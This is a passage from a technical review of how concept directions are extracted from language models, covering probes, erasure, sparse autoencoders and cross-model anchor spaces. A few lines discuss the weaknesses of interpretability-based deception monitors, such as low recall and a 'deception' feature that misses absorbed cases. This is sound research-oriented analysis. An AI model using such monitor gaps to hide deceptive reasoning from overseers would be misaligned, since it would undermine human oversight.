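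Sorting the stories also doesn't require a language model's activations. A difference in means computed from word frequencies alone had a median AUROC of 0.986 on the English stories. "Sorry" appeared in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. To test whether the directions depended on such words, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 30 most distinctive words of each pole in ten pairs with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place". For eight pairs, the new vector had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original. For "utilitarian push", the cosine was only 0.78. Most of the directions don't depend on a few distinctive words, though the remaining vocabulary could still distinguish the poles.

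### Tests outside the stories

To test whether the vectors work on ordinary text, Scherbakov and colleagues took 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages. For each pole, they ranked the texts in each collection by their strongest readings and kept the top 128. They then had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judge the five places in each text with the most extreme readings, and a text passed if at least one place clearly expressed the intended pole. All 1,036 pairs had at least one passing text in every model family, and between 920 and 953 pairs had at least 64 in one of the two collections.

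These results show that the vectors, though built from invented stories, can find real examples of nearly everything on the list. The judge saw only the top 0.1% of each ranking, so we don't know how many examples the vectors miss. This matters for a deception monitor, which needs high recall, the ability to catch most of the deceptive texts. Even among the top-ranked texts, only about half passed.

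The check also cannot distinguish neighbouring concepts. In Qwen3-8B, the vectors for warmth–coldness and empathy–indifference have a cosine similarity of 0.943, so a warm and empathetic passage would count as a success for both. Across all the pairs, the largest shared component runs from good to bad and accounts for more than a fifth of the variation, much as evaluation dominated the antonym axes. Scherbakov and colleagues accept that a high reading may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

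To test steering, they added each vector to the activations while the model answered 24 neutral prompts per pair. gpt-oss-120b, which had also drafted the prompts, rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was and how fluent it was. This procedure came from AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. The average score at the best settings was between 1.18 and 1.27.

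Steering clearly changes a model's answers, but another model's ratings of those answers don't establish what changed. At the highest strength, steering Qwen3-8B at its best layer towards antagonists made 47% of its answers heavily repetitive. In a sample of 20 pairs, steering also raised the share of the stories' characteristic words from 1.87% of all words to 3.99%, and a judge might mistake that vocabulary for the concept. The extra vocabulary is unlikely to fully explain the scores, because its correlation with them was only 0.36 across those pairs. Steering also changed some answers in ways that the label does not cover. For example, steering towards "directness" changed an opinion, which being more direct does not require. Qwen3-8B normally answered that eating vegetables can be enjoyable, but when steered it answered that it is not.

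On longer tasks, such as mathematics and science questions, Qwen3-8B's reasoning moved sharply towards confidence near the end when its answer was correct, but not when it was wrong. Unfinished attempts may explain part of this difference, because 63 of the 127 incorrect attempts never reached a final answer, and reasoning that breaks off halfway is unlikely to end confidently. The result therefore doesn't establish that the vector tracks whether the model has solved the problem.

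### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its success may reflect what it learned from the labels more than how the model represents the concept. Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that predicts each word's part of speech, the control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random category, so that "dog" might always be category 3 and "run" always category 1. The probe can succeed at this task only by memorising each word's category. Testing on new texts cannot expose this memorisation, because the same words recur in them.

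Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random categories would have a selectivity of only 5 points, and its high accuracy would be weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were usually more selective than small neural networks, which supports the preference for simple probes. A difference in means has even less capacity to memorise, since it only takes averages. But a control task does not show whether a probe that has found a real regularity has been given the right label. If apologies distinguish the two sets of texts, a probe labelled as detecting some other concept may be detecting apologies, even if it is highly selective.

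### Whether the model uses the information

Even a correctly labelled direction may not affect what the model does. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a system screening job applications may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it.

Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, applied the influence test for concept activation vectors to two systems that grade spoken English. They trained classifiers to recognise attributes such as a speaker's age or first language from the activations, then compared each classifier's vector with the gradient, the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest. If the two are at right angles, a small step along the vector leaves the score unchanged. They found that how well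 a classifier recovered an attribute did not reliably indicate how much that attribute influenced the score.

The choice between a filter and a pattern matters here too, because an auditor who uses a classifier's vector could report a bias that does not exist. In the earlier example with two entries, suppose the score depends only on the second entry, so that the gradient is (0, 1). The difference in means, (1, 0), has a cosine of 0 with the gradient, which is correct because the concept does not affect the second entry. The classifier's vector, (1, −0.8), has a cosine of −0.62 with the gradient, which would wrongly suggest that the concept lowers the score.

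Erasure tests remove the concept from the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the researcher trains a linear probe, removes its direction from every activation, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than guessing. One round is often not enough. In the two-entry example, a new classifier still gets about 59% right after the component along (1, −0.8) is removed. A second round would remove everything left, so the method can remove much more than the concept. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the model's word predictions depended on that property.

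LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, does less damage. It measures the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. With activations measured from their overall mean, the example becomes:

x′ = x − (x₁ − 0.8x₂)(1, 0) = (0.8x₂, x₂)

After LEACE changes the activations, both sets of texts have the same mean, so no linear probe trained with a standard loss can do better than always predicting the overall proportions. The average squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for setting the first entry to zero. If the model then performs worse at a task, and removing something unrelated doesn't have the same effect, the model was probably using what LEACE removed.

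If performance stays the same after erasure, the conclusion is weaker, because nonlinear information about the concept may remain. One set of texts may cluster near the middle of a direction while the other spreads out on both sides, so their mean readings are equal but their mean squared readings differ. Fel and colleagues found this kind of information in vision models after both LEACE and simple projection, and a model's later layers could use it because they are nonlinear.

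A drop in performance can also come from other properties that correlate with the label. In the data that Labroo and colleagues used, Gujarati speakers scored an average of 3.31 out of 6, while everyone else averaged 3.76. A direction for "Gujarati speaker" taken from these recordings will probably contain some information about proficiency. Erasing it could make the grades less accurate even if the grader had not used first language at all.

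## Directions found by sparse autoencoders and named afterwards

Antonym pairs, contrasting texts and probes all need someone to have a concept in mind first. Scherbakov and colleagues listed 1,036 pairs of concepts, but a model may rely on others nobody would think to list. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, browsed features from SmolLM2, a small open model, and found some for keyboard shortcuts, for dashes and list markers, and for the arrows and bullets that come before menu items. A list can also cover the right subject with the wrong categories, as happened with the black and white stones in OthelloGPT. The problem is most serious for developers who check a model for unexpected behaviour, since they cannot write contrasting texts for a behaviour they have not imagined.

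Subtracting one set of activations from another always produces a vector, even if the model does not treat the chosen concept as a unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead finds a dictionary of directions from the activations alone, and people name the directions afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

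z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + b_dec

Each strength belongs to one dictionary entry, whose direction d is a row or column of the decoder matrix, depending on the notation. The activation rule σ sets most strengths to zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Their dictionaries had 73,728 directions, and in a typical setting about 160 were active at a time.

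Training leaves the language model as it is and adjusts only the encoder and decoder. In the standard version, it minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many entries or using them strongly, and the researcher chooses λ to balance the two. Without the second term, 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions would allow countless exact reconstructions, with no reason to expect any of them to be meaningful. Researchers hope that the sparsest accurate reconstruction uses the same features as the model. They usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could double the lengths and halve the strengths, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

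SAEs differ mainly in the activation rule. ReLU sets negative values to zero. JumpReLU gives each entry a threshold, keeps any value above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. TopK keeps the k largest values and discards the others. BatchTopK does the same over a whole batch of activations, so a complicated passage can use more entries than a simple one.

### One activation through a toy dictionary

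Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for French, (0.6, 0.8) for cooking and (−0.6, 0.8) for poetry. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same three vectors and all biases are zero. The activation (2, 0.1) comes from a French text about neither cooking nor poetry. Its dot products with the three directions are 2, 1.28 and −1.12.

ReLU removes only the negative value, which leaves strengths of 2, 1.28 and 0. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as 2 × (1, 0) + 1.28 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.77, 1.02), with a squared error of 1.44. Most of the 1.28 on cooking is interference from French. A bias of −1.3 on the cooking entry would set it to zero here, but would also reduce the strength for a text about cooking from 2 to 0.7. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.3 also sets cooking to zero here, but would keep the full 2 for the cooking text. The strengths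 become 2, 0 and 0, the reconstruction is (2, 0), and the squared error falls to 0.01. TopK with k = 1 gives the same result.

The penalty on the size of the strengths makes the SAE consistently underestimate them. For example, if French is the only active entry, at strength z, the loss is (2 − z)² + 0.01 + λz. With λ = 0.4, the loss is smallest at z = 1.8 instead of 2. JumpReLU SAEs avoid this too, because their second term counts the active entries regardless of their strength.

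Researchers usually take the concept direction from the decoder. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) justify this in *Steering LLMs?* using Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns. The encoder's weights are a filter, whereas the decoder's direction is what the SAE adds to the reconstruction when the entry is active, so it should be closer to how the model stores the feature.

### From a one-layer model to public suites

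Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) brought SAEs wide attention. Bricken and colleagues trained them on the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer and found thousands of entries, including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and legal language. A year later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One entry was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers held that entry at a high value, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

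Most researchers now download trained SAEs or train their own with public code. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Researchers including Jørgensen and Hansen were still using it in 2026. A second suite, Gemma Scope 2, includes Matryoshka SAEs, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The benchmark collection SAEBench comes with its own SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues used the ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka versions in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026).

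No sparse autoencoder (SAE) variant is clearly best. Korznikov and colleagues focused on BatchTopK and JumpReLU because of their popularity and their results on SAEBench. But *Latent Terms* (2026), which used SAE features for document search, stayed with TopK because neither BatchTopK nor JumpReLU improved its results significantly. Much of the 2026 evidence comes from one small 2024 model, Gemma-2-2B, and may not hold for current models.

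### How features get their names

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces numbered entries, which are named afterwards. Marcílio-Jr and Eler ran 1.7 million sentences through SmolLM2 and its SAE and saved the 16 passages that activated each entry most. They then showed these passages to GPT5-mini, with the activating word in double angle brackets, and asked for a short description of each entry. They obtained descriptions of 36,864 entries.

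Researchers then test the descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write each one from up to 15 passages. A second copy of the model read the description and predicted which of 100 new passages activated the entry. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The descriptions for a fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90.

The score is high, but the test is fairly easy. The 50 passages that do not activate the entry are random, so a description can be much too broad and still succeed. For example, if an entry responds only to the word "insulin", the label "medical terms" would still sort nearly all the passages correctly. Feldhus and Kopf add that language models tend to write descriptions that are too general, and that a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill as much as the quality of the description.

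People therefore still influence the labels by choosing the texts, the wording of the prompt and the model that writes the descriptions. Several of Marcílio-Jr and Eler's labels show this. One describes its entry as responding to interface commands "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", although the brackets almost certainly came from the prompt. Another covers file extensions, the "M" in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", so either the entry has no single meaning or GPT5-mini failed to find it.

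Jørgensen and Hansen named features using the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active and predicted a tag when this share exceeded a threshold. They scored each pairing of a feature and a tag by how many of the predictions were right and how many of the tagged posts the feature identified. After discarding rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches.

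Here the directions come from the model, and the users' tags serve as anchors after training. The labels are easier to check than GPT5-mini's descriptions, but a feature that matches no tag gets no name, so the method loses part of the original advantage.

A name based on what activates a feature may also fail to predict what the feature does. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts where it was active and measured how the scores of possible next words changed. If a feature worked like a single direction, removing it should shift the scores in much the same way each time, but few features did this. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, often had effects confined to a few directions. The effects were scattered widely for features that helped the model copy words or follow a rule in the prompt, probably because the word to be copied was different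 each time. A feature accurately labelled "copying" could therefore be useless as a direction for steering.

### The interpretability illusion

The choice of texts can change a label completely. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues read the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. A neuron's top sentences in one dataset often shared a clear theme, but its top sentences in another dataset shared a different theme that was just as clear. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

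Suppose a unit's activation is 5 on texts about royal weddings and 3 on texts about baseball. Someone who labels the unit from its top passages in a news collection will see only weddings, while someone who uses a collection of sports forums will see only baseball. Each label will fit its own collection, and neither person will have a reason to suspect the other meaning.

This problem should affect SAE features less than neurons, since the sparsity penalty favours features with one meaning. It can still affect them because their labels usually come from only the passages that activate them most strongly, for example sixteen passages out of 1.7 million sentences, or about 0.001%. Testing weaker activations as well, as Korznikov and colleagues did, catches some of these errors, but only for topics that the chosen texts contain. Jørgensen and Hansen consider steering a better check because it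 tests the feature's effect directly and does not depend on which texts activate it.

### Splitting and absorption

The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary, and this affects which concepts appear in it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had separate entries for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It happens because narrower entries let the SAE rebuild activations more accurately without using more entries at once.

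There is little sign that splitting stops at some smallest set of concepts. If it did, it would be harmless. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split an entry for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The model may well use both the whole and the parts, and the training objective does not determine which of them a person should count as the concept.

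Feature absorption is a worse problem for anyone who relies on a label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described it in *A Is for Absorption* (2024), using features for a word's first letter. A feature may seem to detect words that start with S but fail to activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" encodes its first letter instead.

The sparsity penalty can lead a sparse autoencoder to combine two concepts in one direction. Suppose the model stores "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "is the word 'short'" along (0, 1), so the activation for "short" is (1, 1). An autoencoder that learns these two directions needs both at strength 1 to reconstruct the activation, for a total of 2. If it learns (0.71, 0.71) instead of (0, 1), it can reconstruct the activation from that direction alone at strength 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty, whether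 the loss adds up the strengths or counts the active directions. The direction labelled "starts with S" is then inactive for "short", so its label is wrong for that word, and adding the (0.71, 0.71) direction to steer towards "short" also adds "starts with S".

The same could happen to an entry labelled "deception". If one common kind of deception has its own entry, the general entry may not activate on those cases, and reading its top-activating texts would not reveal the gap.

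Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, are the best-known remedy. They use nested dictionaries, in which the first few entries must rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger group must do so, and so on. If the first group has an entry for "starts with S" but none for "short", the "starts with S" entry has to be active on "short" to keep the group's error down. But a small group has too few entries to separate concepts that often occur together, so it may merge them, a problem known as feature hedging.

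Another remedy is to penalise similar directions. In the example, the absorbed direction has a cosine of 0.71 with "starts with S", so a penalty on cosines would discourage it. Korznikov and other researchers built OrtSAE, an SAE that uses this kind of penalty. But if the model stores related concepts in overlapping directions, as the antonym axes suggest for "good" and "soft", the penalty would make the SAE's directions less like the model's.

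### What the dictionary leaves out

The reconstruction is never exact. In the toy example, it left out (0, 0.1). The fully trained SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues explained about 85% of the variance in the middle-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B, leaving about 15% unexplained.

An SAE's reconstruction of an activation leaves out information that the model uses. The post *sae reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* tested this by replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with randomly altered activations equally far from the originals. The SAE's errors changed the model's predictions for the next word significantly more than the random errors did. A list of the SAE's active entries can therefore omit information that the model was relying on.

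One remedy is to train the SAE to preserve the model's final output as well as, or instead of, the activation. For steering, researchers often add the error back. Jørgensen and Hansen compute e = x − x̂, set the chosen feature's strength to a new value α, decode, and then add e. Since the decoder is linear, this is the same as

x′ = x + (α − z)d

where z is the feature's original strength. In the toy example, raising French from 2 to 5 changes (2, 0.1) to (5, 0.1). The error no longer affects the result, and the procedure reduces to adding a direction, by an amount that differs from token to token. It does nothing for someone who wants a complete account of what the model represents.

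### Comparisons with random dictionaries

These problems concern SAEs that have at least partly found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual scores are enough to establish that an SAE has done so. They first used artificial activations whose true features they knew, making each one by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, with the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

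When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a second test, some features were much more common than others, as is probably true of real text. All four SAEs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

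A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the directions are right, and rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. The exact percentages may not carry over to language models. The artificial activations had one active feature for every 5 dimensions, while the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B used about one for every 14, which should cause less interference. However, Korznikov and colleagues argue that real features are harder to recover because they are correlated, unlike the artificial ones.

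No one knows the right answer for a real model, so the researchers compared trained SAEs with versions in which one part stayed random. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and never changed. In the second, they could move, but only as long as their cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed. Everything else was trained as usual. For BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues obtained these averages over three runs:

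| Version | Variance explained | Probing with the best entry | Probing with five entries | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately one or five entries identify a labelled concept, such as the topic of a news item. Causal editing tests whether replacing some of the strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The descriptions were also nearly as good, averaging 0.87 against 0.90 for the trained SAE.

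Korznikov and colleagues emphasise a comparison that uses the best random version for each measure, but no single version matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one entry and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

Some of the apparent ties are also weak evidence, because the editing test could hardly have distinguished a good SAE from a bad one at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B or in Llama-3-8B. The editing score averages two parts, whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would fail the first and pass the second, for a score of about 0.5. The trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 in these two cases. One random version for Llama-3-8B scored 0.485, even though it explained none of the variance and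 was no better than guessing at probing.

The nearly random decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with another, learned direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The decoder's success at editing therefore does not show that random directions work. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, which is harder to attribute to learning because that limit leaves room for a cosine of only about 0.31 with a learned direction.

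The fixed random decoder matters most for concept directions, because its best entry identified a concept almost as well as the trained SAE's best entry did, even though the entry's direction was random. Probing and labelling depend only on the strengths, which come from the trained encoder. A researcher could therefore label an entry accurately, take its direction from the decoder as usual, and get a vector unrelated to the concept. The editing score of 0.55, barely above that of doing nothing, fits this explanation. Even when a label passes its test, the direction needs separate evidence, because the test only checks when the entry is active.

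Labels can also score well when the language model has not been trained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and obtained descriptions that scored about as well as those for trained models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high scores for a random version of GPT-2. A random network's activations still carry information about which words are in the text, so an entry that responds to one word is easy to describe. An accurate label of this kind doesn't show what the model learned in training.

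Other tests do distinguish trained SAEs from random directions. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used SAE features to examine predictions about clinical trials. For each trial attribute, it selected the best feature on half of the trials and scored that feature on the other half. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.40 for the SAE, 0.22 for random directions and 0.14 for neurons. Names for the SAE's features also passed verification significantly more often than names for random directions. But when probes used the features to predict whether a trial would be completed, the SAE outperformed random directions by 1.8 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

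Longer training may also help separate runs find the same directions. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found that SAEs trained on a small transformer reached their final reconstruction error within about 20 passes through the data, while the directions from separate runs continued to converge for more than 1,000. Korznikov and colleagues likewise saw the explained variance level off after 5% of training, when most directions were still close to their random starting points. Researchers who stop training once the reconstruction is good may therefore stop before the directions have settled. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves, and recommend training the random versions alongside any new design.

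### Concept Component Analysis

SAEs rest on a hypothesis about how models store features, and it does not specify what an entry's strength measures. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to derive the answer from an account of how text arises. They assume that hidden concepts, such as topic, tense and sentiment, lie behind every text, and that each concept c takes one of a few values. The concepts determine both the context x and the next word y:

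P(x, y) = Σ P(x | c) P(y | c) P(c)

The sum runs over all combinations of values. Because of the dot products in a language model's last step, differences between the next words' log-probabilities are linear in its final vector f(x). By combining these two facts, they show that

f(x) ≈ A · [log P(c₁ | x), log P(c₂ | x), …] + b

Each column of the matrix A is the direction for one value of one concept. The coefficient on "French", for example, would be the log probability that the text is French, given the input so far. Each coefficient therefore has a definite meaning, unlike readings from the SAE or the antonym axes.

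The theorem assumes that the word vectors are varied enough to determine f(x), that the context leaves almost no doubt about the value of any concept, and that changing the next word barely alters the probabilities of the concepts. The second condition is demanding, because the opening words of a text often leave its topic and tone undecided. Liu and colleagues consider it mild because similar proofs usually assume no doubt at all. The theorem also covers only the final vector, whereas most SAEs in use are applied to the middle layers.

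As in training an SAE, there may be more concept values than dimensions, so recovering the log-probabilities may have many solutions. Liu and colleagues also assume sparsity, but they penalise an approximation of the probabilities rather than the size of the log-probabilities. A probability of 0.99 has a logarithm of −0.01, and a probability of 0.01 has a logarithm of −4.6. Penalising the size of the logarithms, as an SAE would, therefore pushes them all towards 0, and so towards the conclusion that every concept is present. The method also replaces the encoder's ReLU with a normalisation step, because logarithms of probabilities are negative and ReLU would set them to 0.

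To evaluate the method, they trained a linear classifier on Park and colleagues' word pairs for each of 27 concepts and measured how strongly the discovered features correlated with its output. The correlation was about 0.70–0.80 for the best version of their method and 0.60–0.70 for the SAEs. They had chosen their settings partly by this correlation on the smallest model, which may have favoured their method somewhat. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, their method often did better than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant.

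This evaluation again relies on human-chosen anchors. The theorem defines what a feature measures without identifying the concept, and Liu and colleagues identified the concepts by comparing the features with word pairs that people had chosen.

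## Coordinates from reference prompts and from the model's vocabulary

A dictionary from a sparse autoencoder describes only the model it was trained on, because each entry is a list of numbers in that model's coordinates. Another model, or the same model trained again, arranges its activations differently, so the list is meaningless there. Some researchers therefore describe an activation by its relation to many fixed reference points, such as a standard set of prompts or the tokens in the vocabulary. Rotating the coordinate system changes the numbers but not these relations, just as turning a map upside down doesn't change the distances between cities.

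### Cosines with a set of anchors

In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small network several times on images of handwritten digits. Each run gave the images different coordinates, but the arrangements were nearly rotated copies of one another, so the angles between images stayed about the same.

They therefore replaced each vector x with its cosines to a set of anchors, which are ordinary inputs run through the same network:

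r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_N))

Suppose two anchors lie at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and x lies at (0.8, 0.6). The cosines between x and the two anchors are 0.8 and 0.96. A second network has the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size, so the anchors lie at (0, 2) and (−1.6, 1.2), and x lies at (−1.2, 1.6). The raw coordinates look unrelated to the first set, but the cosines are still 0.8 and 0.96.

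Shifting or stretching the activations does change the description. Adding (1, 0) to all three original vectors raises the first cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, so the activations need a common centre. Stretching one coordinate also changes the cosines, and the output formula discussed earlier allows such a stretch. The method thus relies on separately trained networks differing mainly by rotation and scale. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) proposes whitening, which would undo a stretch, and learned anchors.

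The assumption held fairly well for FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of English word vectors trained on different texts. A word's two vectors had an average cosine of 0.01. When Moschella and colleagues described each word by its cosines to 300 random words, the average cosine between its two descriptions was 0.86. The finer detail matched less well. The overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbours in one set and in the other was only 0.34 to 0.39, where 1 would mean identical neighbours.

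They also trained a classifier to tell good product reviews from bad ones using an English model's descriptions, then gave it a Spanish model's descriptions without further training. The anchors were English reviews and their Spanish translations. On Spanish reviews, the classifier's F1 score was 83, compared with 44 using raw vectors and 90 on English reviews. On Japanese reviews, it was 66. Using parallel Wikipedia sentences as anchors worked nearly as well for Spanish, with a score of 79, so the anchors did not have to resemble the reviews. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the method does need a correspondence in the data, which means someone has to know which input to one model matches which input to the other.

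### The Anchor Coordinate Space

Kim and Han applied this idea to concept directions. They drew the 300 reference prompts from 15 HELM scenarios, 20 from each, and read each model at the last token. The prompts' activations, centred on their average μ and scaled to length 1, form the rows of a matrix Â. The description of an activation h is then

π(h) = Â (h − μ) / ‖h − μ‖

For a concept direction v they used Âv/‖v‖, without subtracting μ, because a difference between two activations has no location.

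They computed each direction by difference in means, with 100 pairs of prompts per concept, and averaged its descriptions over several source models to get a shared direction c. To steer a new model, they had to turn these 300 numbers back into a vector of the right size:

v′ = Âᵀc = c₁â₁ + c₂â₂ + … + c₃₀₀â₃₀₀

Here Â comes from the new model, so v′ is a mixture of the new model's activations on the reference prompts. Each prompt's weight depends on how closely the concept direction resembled that prompt's activations in the source models. The new model needs to process only the 300 prompts and no examples of the concept.

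Back-projection tilts a direction towards whatever varies most among the reference prompts, so it does not exactly reverse the projection. For example, a plane might contain ten anchors, eight along the first coordinate (four on each side) and two along the second (one on each side). The direction (0.6, 0.8) would then come back as (4.8, 1.6), which points mostly along the first coordinate.

The choice of prompts also affects comparisons between directions. In the same example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have a cosine of −0.28, but their ten-number descriptions have a cosine of 0.38. Two directions more than 90 degrees apart can therefore look somewhat similar in the shared space.

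### Similarity across five model families

The ten concepts, which Kim and Han call behavioural axes, were refusal, mathematics, scientific reasoning, factual knowledge, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), toxicity, sentiment, emotion, gender bias and race bias. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families and had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Among the first four families, descriptions of the same axis in two models had an average cosine of +0.79. Mathematics averaged 0.94 and refusal 0.91, but scientific reasoning only 0.57. Gemma's average similarity to the other four was +0.19. Its mathematics axis matched theirs at about +0.62, but its axes for factual knowledge and scientific reasoning had slightly negative similarity to theirs. A "factual" direction taken from the other families would therefore be useless or counterproductive in Gemma.

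The figure of +0.79 is probably somewhat too high, because Kim and Han tried seven depths in each model and kept the layer that maximised the similarity between families, the same quantity they reported. Choosing the layer this way also weakens their claim that a new model needs no labelled examples, since measuring that similarity requires the new model's own direction for every axis, and those directions come from labelled prompts.

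The practical effect seems small. Reading every model at five-eighths of its depth instead gave slightly better detection than using the selected layers (an average AUROC of 0.91 against 0.90 over all five families). The similarity was also stable across a broad range of middle layers.

To interpret +0.79, we also need to know how similar *different* axes are across models, since an uneven set of prompts can make any two directions look alike. Different axes appear to be less similar, because in Kim and Han's two-dimensional plot each axis forms its own cluster across the four families, except for the two bias axes, which overlap heavily.

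The toxicity axis may also reflect differences in style between its online comments and news items. Three other axes also take their two ends from different benchmarks. For example, the mathematics axis contrasts school word problems with exam questions on other subjects, and the factual axis contrasts exam questions with survey questions about opinions.

If shared style explained the similarity, these four axes should agree across models more than the six whose ends come from one benchmark. Among the four similar families, the four axes average 0.81 and the six average 0.78, so style is unlikely to be the main cause. The labels could still be wrong, because two models can agree perfectly on a direction for exam formatting. Even an axis with a single source can have a doubtful name. The "refusal" axis contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones and contains no refusals, so "harmful request"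 would describe it better.

### Detection and steering in an unseen family

For detection, Kim and Han trained logistic regression on the descriptions from four model families and tested it on the fifth. When the fifth was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, it chose the correct axis out of ten for 83% of prompts on average, and classifiers separating the two ends of a single axis had an average AUROC of 0.95. With Gemma as the fifth, these figures fell to 16% and 0.74. The number of reference prompts mattered little. With Mistral as the target, 75 did almost as well as 300.

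The ten-way result may reflect differences between benchmarks more than differences between concepts. Eight of the ten axes each take their positive examples from a benchmark that no other axis uses for positive examples, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the benchmark. Gender bias and race bias share a benchmark, and the classifier confuses these two axes most. On Mistral it identified all of the gender-bias prompts and only 1% of the race-bias prompts. Kim and Han conclude that the two kinds of bias occupy one region of the space, but a classifier that recognised benchmarks would make the same mistake.

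The reference prompts could make this easier. Three of the benchmarks, including GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, supply both positive examples and anchors. Kim and Han checked that no prompt appeared in both sets, but a new GSM8K problem will still resemble the twenty GSM8K anchors in format.

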